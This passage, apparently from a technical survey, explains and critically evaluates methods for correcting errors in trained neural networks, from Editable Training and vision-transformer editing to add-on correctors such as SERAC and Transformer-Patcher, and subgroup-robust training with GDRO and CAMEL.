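These are the best results in the paper. Match Ranks reduces the damage by a factor of 11 compared with distillation alone, and every correction succeeded. Realistic edits also seem easier in general. With distillation alone, the drawdown was 2.80% for random labels and 1.62% for realistic edits, probably because the right class already has a fairly high score, so the weights don't have to move as far.

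The researchers were surprised that training on real failures worked no better than matching their ranks. A model's owner therefore needs only a rough idea of how wrong the model tends to be, not a large collection of its mistakes. Even with the best version, correcting one photograph changes the total number of errors by 73. Drawdown measures the net change, so an edit that breaks some predictions and repairs others may affect more than 73 images. Whether the edit is acceptable depends on how much worse the corrected mistake is than the errors it introduces.

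### Does a correction carry over to similar images?

The paper's only test of generalisation also uses the hard photographs. For each of the 1,000, Sinitsin and colleagues found the most similar image in the test set by comparing features from another classifier, InceptionV3. They edited the model on five augmentations (altered copies) of the hard photograph, then tested it on five augmentations of the similar image. The model gave the similar image the edited class 86.7% of the time after training with random targets, and 85.9% after training with Match Ranks.

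The paper mentions no check that the neighbour belongs to the same class as the edited image, so these high figures may include errors counted as successes. Suppose the hard photograph shows a squirrel that the model takes for a sea lion. InceptionV3 could easily make a similar mistake, since such photographs are hard for neural networks in general, and the closest image by InceptionV3's features might be a real sea lion. If the edited model then calls the sea lion a squirrel, the test counts this as a success, even though locality should prevent this kind of overreach. The low drawdown doesn't rule this out, because each edit has just one nearest neighbour, and the model could misclassify that image even if its total number of errors changes by only 73.

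A neighbour that does belong to the same class can also raise the score without the edit having helped, because the model may have classified it correctly beforehand. The paper doesn't give the rate before editing, or the rate for a network without Editable Training. The two percentages therefore show that the edited label spreads to similar-looking images, but not how often it should have. A test of generalisation would have to count only neighbours that share the true class and that the model misclassified before the edit.

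### Successive edits and translation

The results so far are for single edits, each applied to the original weights. Sinitsin and colleagues also applied edits one after another and plotted the ResNet-18's error rate as the edits accumulated, with and without Match Ranks, over ten runs. They conclude that their approach handles sequences of edits, although they trained no network on them. These results appear only in a graph, so they are less precise than those for single edits.

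On German-to-English translation, Editable Training more than halved the drop in BLEU per edit, to 0.35, with an editor that changed only the last layer of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation. Cutting the step size to about a third reduced the drop to 0.17 but raised the average number of steps per edit from about 3 to 5.5. The researchers don't report results for an ordinary model edited with this smaller step size, so part of the second improvement could come from the smaller steps alone.

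### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

The next influential method for classifiers changed prediction rules instead of predictions on single images. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) modifies how a network treats a visual concept, for instance to make it ignore a misleading feature. It changes one layer so that the new concept produces the same internal features as one the network already knows. The user has to know which concept is causing the error, where it is in the image and what it should count as. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* tries to avoid this image-by-image work by changing the prediction rule for a whole class at once.

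Many image classifiers are now *vision transformers*, which process an image as a set of patches. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also used practice edits, but to train a second network instead of the classifier. This *hypernetwork* selects which of the classifier's weights an editor may change. For practice, they pasted part of an unrelated picture onto a photograph, which usually changes the classifier's prediction. The hypernetwork had to select a small set of weights so that a few gradient steps on them would restore the prediction for the clean photograph. Training it took about nine hours on one graphics card.

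To correct a real mistake, the hypernetwork selects as many weights as the user specifies, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them. Changing fewer weights improves locality but makes the correction less likely to carry over to similar images. Part of the benefit seems to come from changing few weights, whichever they are, because random selection was significantly worse than the hypernetwork's choice only when less than 1.65% of the model's weights were selected.

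Their tests address two weaknesses of the 2020 tests. To measure generalisation, they collected 2,354 photographs from Flickr and sorted them into 16 groups by the right label and the classifier's wrong one, such as volleyballs that it takes for basketballs. After correcting the classifier's error on one photograph, they checked the others in its group. The photographs in a group share the same true class and the same mistake, which the nearest-neighbour test could not guarantee. Two more groups contain generated images, with 860 oil paintings in one and 1,092 objects under stage lighting in the other. The paintings cover 22 classes, so a correction in that group is meant to help with a style as well as a single class.

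Yang and colleagues argue that the ImageNet validation set is too easy a test of locality, because the classifier is so confident on most of the images that an edit rarely changes its predictions. They picked 2,071 images near the classifier's decision boundaries. If they are right, an average over all 50,000 validation images can hide considerable damage on images like these. This may apply less to the ResNet-18 of 2020, which misclassified 31% of the validation images before any edit and so probably had many more of them near its decision boundaries.

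Nearly every method tested could correct a single photograph, but almost none combined good generalisation with good locality. Editors built for language models did badly. When correcting errors on the Flickr photographs, MEND and the editor of De Cao and colleagues changed the predictions for too many borderline images, and their corrections generalised poorly from one generated image to another. The hypernetwork's selection gave the best trade-off between generalisation and locality, though only for one edit at a time.

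Researchers still disagree about which part of a vision transformer to edit. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the attention modules harmed locality, and chose the feed-forward networks in blocks 8 to 10. A year later, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, reported that the attention modules influence predictions more strongly. Their method finds the parts of the attention modules most responsible for an error, removes the features these parts contribute, and learns an adjustment that protects unrelated images. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier methods. The two findings are compatible, because fine-tuning a module's weights differs from removing some of its output. For convolutional networks, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* questions always editing the last convolutional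 layer, and estimates which layer would help most for each error.

### Many corrections at once

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, return to locality with a method that is easy to understand from the two-weight example. There, an edit had no effect on the input $(2, -1)$ because its dot product with the edited input was zero. X-Edit looks for changes with this property on purpose. It takes 500 training images that the classifier gets right, called anchors, and collects their features at the layer to be edited in a matrix $K_0$. It then computes a projection $P$ that removes from any weight change $\Delta W$ the part that would affect them:

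$$(W + \Delta W P)\,K_0 = W K_0$$

The layer's output for the anchor features therefore stays approximately the same, whatever the correction. It can change slightly because the method also allows changes along directions in which the anchor features are very weak. The method gives no guarantee for images outside the anchor set.

The researchers tested X-Edit on medical images. They tried to correct all the mistakes in an edit set, then measured accuracy on separate test images. On a collection of skin images with 93 mistakes, X-Edit corrected 92 and lost 1.0 percentage point of test accuracy. Fine-tuning corrected all 93 but lost 4.0 points, and Yang and colleagues' method corrected 77 and lost 28.4 points. On one liver-scarring grading task, fine-tuning lost 56.7 points while correcting eight mistakes, and X-Edit lost 4.3 points (about six of the 141 test cases).

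The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Yang and colleagues had designed and tested theirs for single corrections and said that larger batches remained to be explored. Liu and colleagues also trained the gradient-based baselines for ten rounds with Adam, the step rule that did by far the most damage in the 2020 comparison. The editor of Sinitsin and colleagues, by contrast, stops as soon as the label is right. This may be one reason elastic weight consolidation, which had helped a lot on CIFAR-10, was hardly better than plain fine-tuning here.

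| | Sinitsin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested labels | random, later the true ones | true | true |
| Corrections before measuring damage | one, plus a test of sequences | one | 3 to 93 |
| Images for measuring damage | full test or validation set | 2,071 borderline images | full test set |
| Test of generalisation | nearest neighbour, class not checked | other images with the same mistake or style | none |

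Tests have become more realistic since 2020, but none of these three covers everything a model's owner would want to know. Liu and colleagues measure the total damage after many corrections, which matters most for a system in daily use, but they don't check whether a correction helps with the next similar patient. Two papers on models that take both images and text do more to test whether corrections carry over to similar cases. *ReasonEdit* (2026) corrects real errors and tests generalisation on new images that it generates from captions, so the right answer is known in advance. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* corrects the model on a scan with one finding and then tests it on scans that show several.

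All these methods require that someone has already found the mistake and knows the right answer. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), an AI agent instead diagnoses and repairs a vision model that has started to fail in use, for example because a software library resizes images differently. For many faults in classifiers, the agent recovered far more of the lost performance than fine-tuning and other standard remedies did, but it had trouble when several faults occurred together. In a model that locates objects in images, it could repair only faults in the output format.

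## Can an error be corrected without changing the network's weights?

Even the best editors so far damage some other predictions, because they change weights that every input passes through. Another approach is to leave the trained network unchanged and add something that overrides or adjusts its output. The simplest addition is a lookup table of exceptions, which overrides the network only when an input exactly matches a stored one. To also correct a second photograph of the same bird, the added part must respond to similar inputs as well as identical ones.

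*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) describes such an add-on as a classifier that sorts inputs into "error" and "normal operation", combined with a changed decision rule for the errors. Most of the difficulty lies in the classifier. If it flags too few inputs as errors, the correction doesn't generalise, and if it flags too many, the correction overrides correct answers.

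### Relabelling stored examples

Sinitsin and colleagues compared Editable Training with two methods that do not change the weights during an edit. The first is Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, a classifier by Papernot and McDaniel (2018). It stores the labelled training images, finds the $k$ whose features are closest to those of a new image, and predicts the new image's label from theirs. To edit a prediction, Sinitsin and colleagues flipped the labels of the nearest neighbours until the prediction changed.

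In a simplified version, the label held by most of a photograph's $k = 10$ neighbours wins. If all ten are labelled "plane" and the user wants "truck", the editor has to relabel six of them. Those six then count as votes for "truck" for every other photograph that has them among its neighbours. Another plane with seven votes for "plane" and three for "truck" would be misclassified if three of its "plane" neighbours were relabelled, because "truck" would then have six votes. A plane with ten votes for "plane" would still be classified correctly after losing three. The correction therefore affects other images with similar features, and does most harm where the vote was already close.

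On CIFAR-10 the drawdown was 1.76% with $k = 10$, almost the same as the 1.77% from editing an ordinary network with RMSProp. With $k = 100$ it fell to 1.05%, but the test error before any edit rose from 6.36% to 7.04%. The sum of test error and drawdown is about 8.1% in both cases, so there is no overall benefit from the larger neighbourhood.

### Adding the same vector to every input

The second method borrows from Conditional Neural Processes, a family of networks that adapt to new examples without gradient steps. An extra block, the encoder, computes a *condition vector* from the misclassified image's features and the desired label. The system then adds this vector to the output of the third chain for every later image.

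Adding the same vector to every image can change the answer for just a few, because many units in the later layers output zero unless their input is positive. Suppose the vector raises the input of one such unit by 1. For the edited image, the input goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the unit switches on. For an unrelated image, it goes from −4 to −3, and the unit stays off. The later layers thus limit which images the edit affects, although they weren't designed to, and images with features close to those of the edited image are the most likely to change with it.

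The network has to learn this behaviour, so Sinitsin and colleagues trained it to classify normally when the vector is zero and to minimise the edit and locality losses when it is not. Of the edits, 98.9% succeeded. The drawdown was 1.06%, against 0.86% for the best comparable network with Editable Training, and test error stayed at 6.33%. The researchers consider the method almost as effective as gradient-based editing and simpler to implement. The edit itself leaves the weights unchanged, but the owner must train the network for it beforehand, as with Editable Training.

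### Cutting off a mistake with a plane

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) proposed attaching a single artificial neuron to a system already in use. The neuron takes $n$ numbers from inside the system, such as the features in one of its last layers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum passes a threshold, the neuron reverses the system's decision.

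Geometrically, each input is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the neuron is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. The corrector is local if the mistake lies on one side and everything else lies on the other. This is nearly always possible in high dimensions, but usually impossible in two, where a straight line can't cut off a point in the middle of a cloud.

The argument starts with points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. A smaller ball of radius 0.8 fills $0.8^n$ of that volume, which is 64% in two dimensions but only 0.0014% in 50. A random point in 50 dimensions therefore almost certainly lies in the outer shell, more than 0.8 from the centre. Now place a hyperplane at distance 0.8 from the centre, at right angles to the line that runs from the centre to the mistake. It slices off a cap that contains the mistake. Half a ball of radius $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}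 = 0.6$ is big enough to cover this cap, so the cap holds at most $0.6^n/2$ of the volume. That allows up to 18% in two dimensions, but in 50 it is about four parts in a trillion. For $M$ other points, the chance that a single neuron isolates the mistake is at least

$$(1 - 0.8^n)\left(1 - \frac{0.6^n}{2}\right)^M$$

With $n = 50$ and a billion other points, this comes to about 0.996. The stronger property, that *every* point in a set can be separated from all the others, holds with a probability above 0.985 for 1,000 points in 50 dimensions.

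Real features don't fill a ball evenly. Gorban and colleagues simulated two other distributions with 10,000 points each and counted how many points a simple hyperplane could isolate from the rest. In 10 dimensions, it could isolate about 27% of points spread evenly through a cube and 16% of normally distributed points. In 30 dimensions, the figures were 99.9% and 98%.

They then tested correctors on a network that detects pedestrians, using 4,096 features from its second-to-last fully connected layer. The correctors had to remove false alarms, such as a patch of street mistaken for a person. The simple hyperplane from the proof removed a single chosen false alarm but also rejected an average of about 2,400 of 114,000 real pedestrians (2.1%). The features varied far more in some directions than in others, so the ball was a poor model of them. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula,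 corrects for such differences in spread. In each of 25 trials, it removed one false alarm without rejecting any of the 114,000 pedestrians. Computing it takes only an average and a table of how the features vary together, with no training loop.

Cutting off several mistakes with one neuron is harder. With 25 false alarms at once, the discriminant still separated them perfectly, but only if it used more than 87 combined features instead of 50. On street videos that the network had not been trained on, the researchers fitted a new corrector for each video. These results come from a support vector machine, which searches step by step for a good hyperplane:

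| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Correct detections before | Correct detections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH Linthescher | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

On the first video, the corrector did almost no damage. On the second, it removed nine false alarms but lost 118 correct detections, too many for a system meant to detect pedestrians. The paper's conclusion emphasises that one neuron fixed more than ten mistakes without any damage, which is true of a third video, filmed in Nottingham, but not of the second.

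The theorem implies little about generalisation. A hyperplane that separates one point from a billion others may or may not also cut off other views of the same object. In the Nottingham video, Fisher's discriminant removed considerably more false alarms than the researchers had built it on, so these mistakes must have resembled each other. The support vector machine removed fewer additional false alarms, but it also lost real pedestrians more slowly as the researchers built it on more false alarms. Choosing where to put the hyperplane therefore involves the same conflict between generalisation and locality.

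*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) added the requirement that new corrections not destroy earlier ones. This is fairly easy with separate neurons, since adding one doesn't alter the others. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* extended the theory to data that form many small clusters, a more realistic assumption than an even spread.

### A patch for changing data

A pedestrian detector has only two answers, so reversing a wrong one corrects it. With more classes, the added part must also supply the right label, and it may need to do so for thousands of inputs if conditions have changed since training. Kauschke and Fürnkranz, at TU Darmstadt, addressed this problem in *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers*, which treats the existing classifier as a black box and learns separate models for the regions where it errs. One example is a model that predicts failures of a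 factory machine but starts making errors when the manufacturer sells a new version of the machine. Kauschke, Lehmann and Fürnkranz (2019) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Patching Deep Neural Networks for Nonstationary Environments*. They report that their patches adapt quickly to a change and in the long run learn about as well as more complex methods that update the whole network.

*Towards Neural Network Patching*, a technical report by Kauschke and Lehmann (2018), describes three things the system does as newly labelled data arrive.

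1. It trains an *error estimator*, a small network that predicts whether the original network will misclassify an input.
2. It trains a *patch network*, which reads the activations of one inner layer of the original network and learns the right labels.
3. For each new input, it uses the patch's answer if the error estimator expects a mistake, and the original network's answer otherwise.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits and letters that changed partway through. In some tests the images were flipped or gradually rotated, and in others new classes appeared. They combined ten such datasets with three kinds of network, and compared seven versions of patching with updating the whole network and with updating only its later layers. A patch with no error estimator, which answered for every input, had the best average accuracy in 15 of the 30 combinations. The six versions with an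 estimator together had the best average in 11, and updating the whole network did in four (one was a tie). Updating the whole network most often had the highest accuracy at the end, but it usually took longer to reach it.

So the gate often did more harm than good. Kauschke and Lehmann suggest that the estimator is too small to learn where a much larger network goes wrong. The estimator worked better when it predicted the patch's mistakes instead, since the patch is about as simple as the estimator. Training the patch on all new data, including inputs that the original network got right, also helped. A patch trained only on the original network's errors can't handle other inputs that the gate sends it.

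The most instructive test switched the digits from upright to flipped and then back to upright. The original network had not changed and could still read upright digits, but the system as a whole had forgotten them about as badly as a network with updated weights. Freezing the original weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, because the error estimator had kept training on flipped digits and could no longer recognise inputs that the original network could handle. Training the estimator on equal parts stored upright digits and new data solved the problem but slightly reduced accuracy on flipped digits.

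### Facts in a separate store

In these tests, the original network's answer is used only when the gate lets it through. Some language models instead use both an external store and their own weights for every answer. Facts as Experts, by Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), gives BERT a memory of facts, each stored as a subject, relation and object, such as "Natalie Lowe, place of birth, Sydney". Part of the aim was to let people update the model by rewriting an entry.

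Zhu and colleagues tested how well that works by changing 32 facts. The first row shows the result of rewriting the memory alone. For the other rows, they also fine-tuned some of the weights on the new facts while limiting how far those weights could change.

| Weights also tuned | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 60.38% |
| Connections between memory and output | 75.00% | 57.38% |
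| Connections and the last Transformer block | 81.25% | 41.06% |
| All | 75.00% | 53.37% |

Rewriting only the memory leaves accuracy on the unchanged facts at 60.38%, but the model gives the new answer less than half the time. This is better than it looks, because the model gets only about 60% of ordinary facts right. The edit often fails because the model learned the old fact both as an entry in the memory and in the weights of its Transformer. If the entry now says "London" while the weights still favour "Sydney", the model may still answer "Sydney", because nothing in it marks the memory as the more recent source.

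Tuning the connections gave the memory more influence but lowered accuracy on the unchanged facts by 3 points. When these weights were allowed to change slightly more, accuracy on the changed facts reached 85%, but accuracy on the unchanged facts fell by 6.5 points. BERT-Large, which has no such memory and fewer weights in total, reached 77.5% on the changed facts and lost less than 4 points on the others, so the model with a separate store of facts was not clearly easier to correct.

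A gate could avoid the conflict by overriding the Transformer's answer whenever the question concerns a changed fact. Zhu and colleagues tried this too, with a method adapted from the nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020). They stored each of the 32 new answers with the features that BERT-Base computes at the question's blank. If a new question's features lie within a set distance of a stored set, the system returns the corresponding answer. Before any change, this version of BERT answered 28.85% of all questions correctly.

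| Maximum distance | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.13% | 28.62% |
| 7 | 9.38% | 27.33% |
| 8 | 9.38% | 20.29% |
| 10 | 12.50% | 5.91% |
| 12 | 12.50% | 2.29% |

No distance works for the gate. Even with one large enough to open the gate for nearly every question, which ruins the other answers, the system gets only four of the 32 changed facts right. One probable reason is that the test questions are worded differently from the stored sentences, so the closest entry usually belongs to a different fact. Another is that BERT has learned to place blanks with the same answer close together, while the gate depends on questions about the same fact being close together. If a user changes Charles Darwin's birthplace from the UK to France, a question about Shakespeare's birthplace lies close to the stored entry and may also get the answer "France".

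### Gates in language-model editors

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), deals with this by training the gate. It stores each correction as text in an external memory. The gate, called a *scope classifier*, compares each new question with the stored corrections and estimates whether any of them applies. If none does, the original language model answers. Otherwise a second, smaller model receives the question and the most relevant correction and generates the answer. The researchers train the classifier on examples of questions that a correction should and should not affect, so it can learn to recognise a corrected question when it is reworded.

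SERAC also avoids the conflict between two stores, because a smaller model answers questions within a correction's scope instead of the original model. However, somebody has to collect the training examples and train two additional models. The smaller model may also be worse than the original at everything except the corrected fact, which matters if a question requires more than repeating that fact. Mitchell and colleagues compared editors on question answering, fact-checking and dialogue, and found that only SERAC did well on all three.

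*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) puts the gate inside the network. For each mistake it adds a neuron to the last feed-forward layer, or several neurons if the correct output has several words, and leaves all existing weights alone. In simplified form, the layer's output for features $x$ becomes

$$\text{old output} + \max(0,\ k \cdot x + b)\, v$$

The numbers $k$ and $b$ determine when the neuron switches on, and $v$ determines what it adds. The switching condition is the same test that Gorban and colleagues used, a hyperplane that separates the mistake from other inputs. Here gradient descent finds the hyperplane, with one loss term that makes the neuron respond to the mistake and another that keeps it off for a stored sample of other inputs. The researchers report that the method could correct up to thousands of mistakes in succession, and that these corrections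 carried over to equivalent inputs with little effect on unrelated ones. However, each correction makes the network slightly larger, and the protection for unrelated inputs depends on how well the stored sample represents them.

The gate has remained central to later work because editors must handle long sequences of corrections. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that editors which retrieve stored activations protect unrelated answers well but hardly generalise, while editors that change the model's own weights interfere with its existing knowledge. WISE copies part of the network, makes all edits in the copy, and trains a router as the gate that chooses between the copy and the original for each question. The copy can learn corrections through ordinary weight changes, while the original stays intact for questions routed to it.

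## What if a classifier fails on a whole subgroup?

Some mistakes share a cause, and correcting them one by one leaves the cause in place. Goel and colleagues, at Stanford, designed model patching for failures of this kind. One of their examples is the skin cancer classifier that associated coloured bandages with benign lesions. Its training set, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, had 15,482 benign lesions and 1,843 malignant ones. A bandage appeared next to 7,420 of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The classifier might therefore miss a cancer because the patient wore a bandage.

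A second example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in the training set the background usually matches the bird:

| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
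| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly (95%), but it misclassifies every waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers in this area also report *robust accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of them. Sagawa and colleagues instead used *group distributionally robust optimisation* (GDRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group $g$ currently has the highest:

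$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathop{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ stands for the training images in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes larger gradient steps on images from those groups. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for the images the finished classifier classifies.

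With large networks, this objective alone can achieve very little. A ResNet-50 can memorise the whole training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves almost no training loss to reduce even in the worst group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. Ordinary training and GDRO both reached a robust accuracy of only 41.1% on its test images.

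Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by putting a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, GDRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image has the lowest average loss when its errors are in the small groups. Since small groups are easier to memorise, they also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant. This adds about eight times as much for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In their final comparison, GDRO had a robust accuracy of 91.4% and an average accuracy of 93.5%, against 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training.

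With GDRO, the network still has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land to learn from, and nothing in the objective stops it from using the background. Goel and colleagues tried to solve both problems with CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), which generates more images of the rare subgroup and then penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between an original image and its generated versions.

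### Stage 1: translating images between subgroups

CAMEL first learns to turn an image from one subgroup into an image from another subgroup of the same class, such as a landbird on land into a landbird on water. It uses a CycleGAN, which trains two image-generating networks on two unmatched collections of images. One network, $G$, translates from land to water, and the other, $F$, translates from water to land. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, while $G$ and $F$ learn to generate images that the discriminators classify as real.

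A convincing picture of a different landbird on water would also pass this test. The CycleGAN is therefore also trained to minimize a *cycle consistency* loss, which is low only if translating an image to water and back gives something close to the original. An *identity* loss encourages $F$ to leave an image unchanged if it already shows a bird on land. Since both collections contain only landbirds, the main systematic difference between them is the background, so the CycleGAN learns to change the background. Nobody has to describe this difference or remove it by hand, as some earlier researchers did with bandages and skin markings.

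For Waterbirds, the researchers trained one CycleGAN per class, using only 56 images per subgroup for one class and 184 for the other. Training was unstable on CelebA, so they compared generated samples from several points in training and picked the best version. For the skin images, they translated only benign lesions because the dataset had no malignant lesions with bandages.

### Stage 2: retraining the classifier

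The classifier then trains with a loss that has two parts. The first is a version of GDRO that takes the worst subgroup within each class and averages over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SGDRO} = \mathop{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{z \in Z_y}\ \mathop{E}_{\hat P_z} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\Big]$$

$Z_y$ is the set of subgroups in class $y$. Suppose the four losses on Waterbirds are as follows:

| | On land | On water | Worst in class |
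|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

GDRO's loss is 0.9, the highest of the four subgroup losses. CAMEL's is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$ if both classes count equally. Reducing the loss for waterbirds on land from 0.8 to 0.7 would not change GDRO's loss, but it would lower CAMEL's to 0.80. CAMEL therefore works on the weak subgroup of every class at once, even if one class is always harder than the others.

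The second part penalises the classifier for giving different answers to generated versions of the same image. Let $\tilde x_z$ be the version of image $x$ for subgroup $z$, $k$ the number of subgroups in the class, and $\tilde m$ the average of the classifier's predictions on all $k$ versions. The penalty combines two KL divergences:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in Z_y} D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,\tilde m\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,\tilde m\big)$$

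The self-consistency loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is zero when the classifier gives the same probabilities for the bird on land and on water. The translation-consistency loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ also ties these predictions to the one for the real photograph, so that flaws in the generated images matter less. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CAMEL} = \mathcal{L}_{SGDRO} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\mathop{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_t\big]$$

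Suppose the classifier gives "landbird" and "waterbird" the probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ for the version on land and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the version on water. Their average is $(0.7, 0.3)$, their divergences from it are 0.116 and 0.087, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is 0.102. If the real photograph also gets $(0.9, 0.1)$, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is 0.116 and the average of the two losses is 0.109. Goel and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$ for their main Waterbirds result, so this photograph would add 10.9 to the penalty. The ordinary classification loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the correct class gets a probability of 0.5. Such a strong penalty pushes the classifier to ignore the background almost entirely.

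Translating benign lesions could also help with malignant ones. If the classifier has to give a benign lesion the same probabilities with and without a bandage, it can't use the bandage as evidence that a lesion is benign.

### What the theorem guarantees

Goel and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem about *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. The theorem assumes that every image belongs to a *coupled set*, which contains one image from each subgroup of the class, all with the same class features. For Waterbirds, this would be the same bird on land and on water. Within a coupled set, the classifier's prediction should be independent of the background.

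The theorem says that the mutual information between prediction and subgroup, given the coupled set, equals the average disagreement among the predictions within a set. If each class has two subgroups, it also gives an upper limit that depends on the self-consistency loss and on two losses $\mathcal{L}_{CG}$, which measure how far the generated images in each subgroup differ from real ones:

$$I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X]) \le \mathop{E}\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s} + \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{CG}^{1}} + \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{CG}^{2}}\Big)^2$$

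With $\mathcal{L}_s = 0.01$ and both image losses at 0.04, the limit is $(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)^2 = 0.25$. Perfect consistency would lower it only to 0.16, since the classifier could still treat real images differently from generated ones. For comparison, the mutual information can't exceed 0.69 with two equally common subgroups. The strength of the guarantee is therefore limited by the quality of the CycleGAN's images. The proof also measures image quality with a discriminator that takes the real and generated image together as input, whereas the experiments used the standard CycleGAN, whose cycle loss compares pixel values. The theorem is a good reason to combine the two stages, but its guarantee doesn't cover the classifiers trained in the experiments.

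The assumption of coupled sets is also more plausible for some data than for others. It holds almost by construction for Waterbirds, and with images of lesions, it is easy to imagine the same lesion without a bandage. In CelebA, the subgroups are men and women, and it is much less clear which woman would be the counterpart of a given man.

### How much it helped

The researchers compared CAMEL with ordinary training and GDRO on four datasets. In one, made for this comparison, the task is to classify digits as even or odd. Most odd digits in the training data have a zigzag line through them, while most even ones do not.

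| Robust accuracy | Ordinary training | GDRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.47% | 93.31% | 97.77% |
| CelebA, with most non-blonde women removed from training | 62.22% | 82.20% | 83.90% |
| Waterbirds | 72.71% | 83.81% | 89.12% |
| Skin lesions | 65.59% | 64.97% | 77.45% |

CAMEL has the highest robust accuracy on all four datasets, though its lead on CelebA is smaller than the variation between GDRO's three runs. On the digits, the estimated mutual information between features and subgroup was 0.02 for CAMEL, 0.33 for GDRO and 0.67 for ordinary training.

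GDRO's 83.81% on Waterbirds is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for it because Goel and colleagues used a harder version of the task. They kept the whole image, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had cropped the images to the centre, which removed some of the misleading background. CAMEL's 89.12% is therefore an improvement on GDRO under the same conditions and isn't directly comparable with the original 91.4%.

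In the skin lesion test, the worst subgroup for ordinary training and GDRO was the malignant class, so the gain matters to patients. CAMEL recognised 78.86% of the cancers, compared with 65.59% for ordinary training. But these results need more care because, according to the appendix, they come from the validation set, which the researchers also used to choose their settings. That set contained only 204 malignant lesions, so the difference is about 27 lesions.

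CAMEL was also no better than ordinary training on AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher cancer score than a random benign one. Both scored about 92.5%. An ordinary classifier with a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant would also have caught more cancers, with more false alarms, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. However, none of the malignant lesions used for evaluation had a bandage either, so relying on bandages still helped the ordinary classifier's AUROC. If CAMEL matched it without that help, it probably made better use of the lesion itself. Measuring accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages would test this most directly. Goel and colleagues made such images by pasting bandages onto photographs of cancers. Heat maps suggest that CAMEL shifted the classifier's attention from the bandage to the lesion, but they don't report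 its accuracy on these images.

### Was the CycleGAN necessary?

Training a CycleGAN for each class is the most laborious part of the method, so Goel and colleagues tried replacing the CycleGANs on Waterbirds with ordinary *data augmentation*, such as rotations, flips and colour changes, which have nothing to do with the background. They kept the rest of stage 2 and varied the strength of the consistency penalty.

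| Robust accuracy | $\lambda = 20$ | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from both subgroups, no augmentation | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| CycleGAN | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| Both | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

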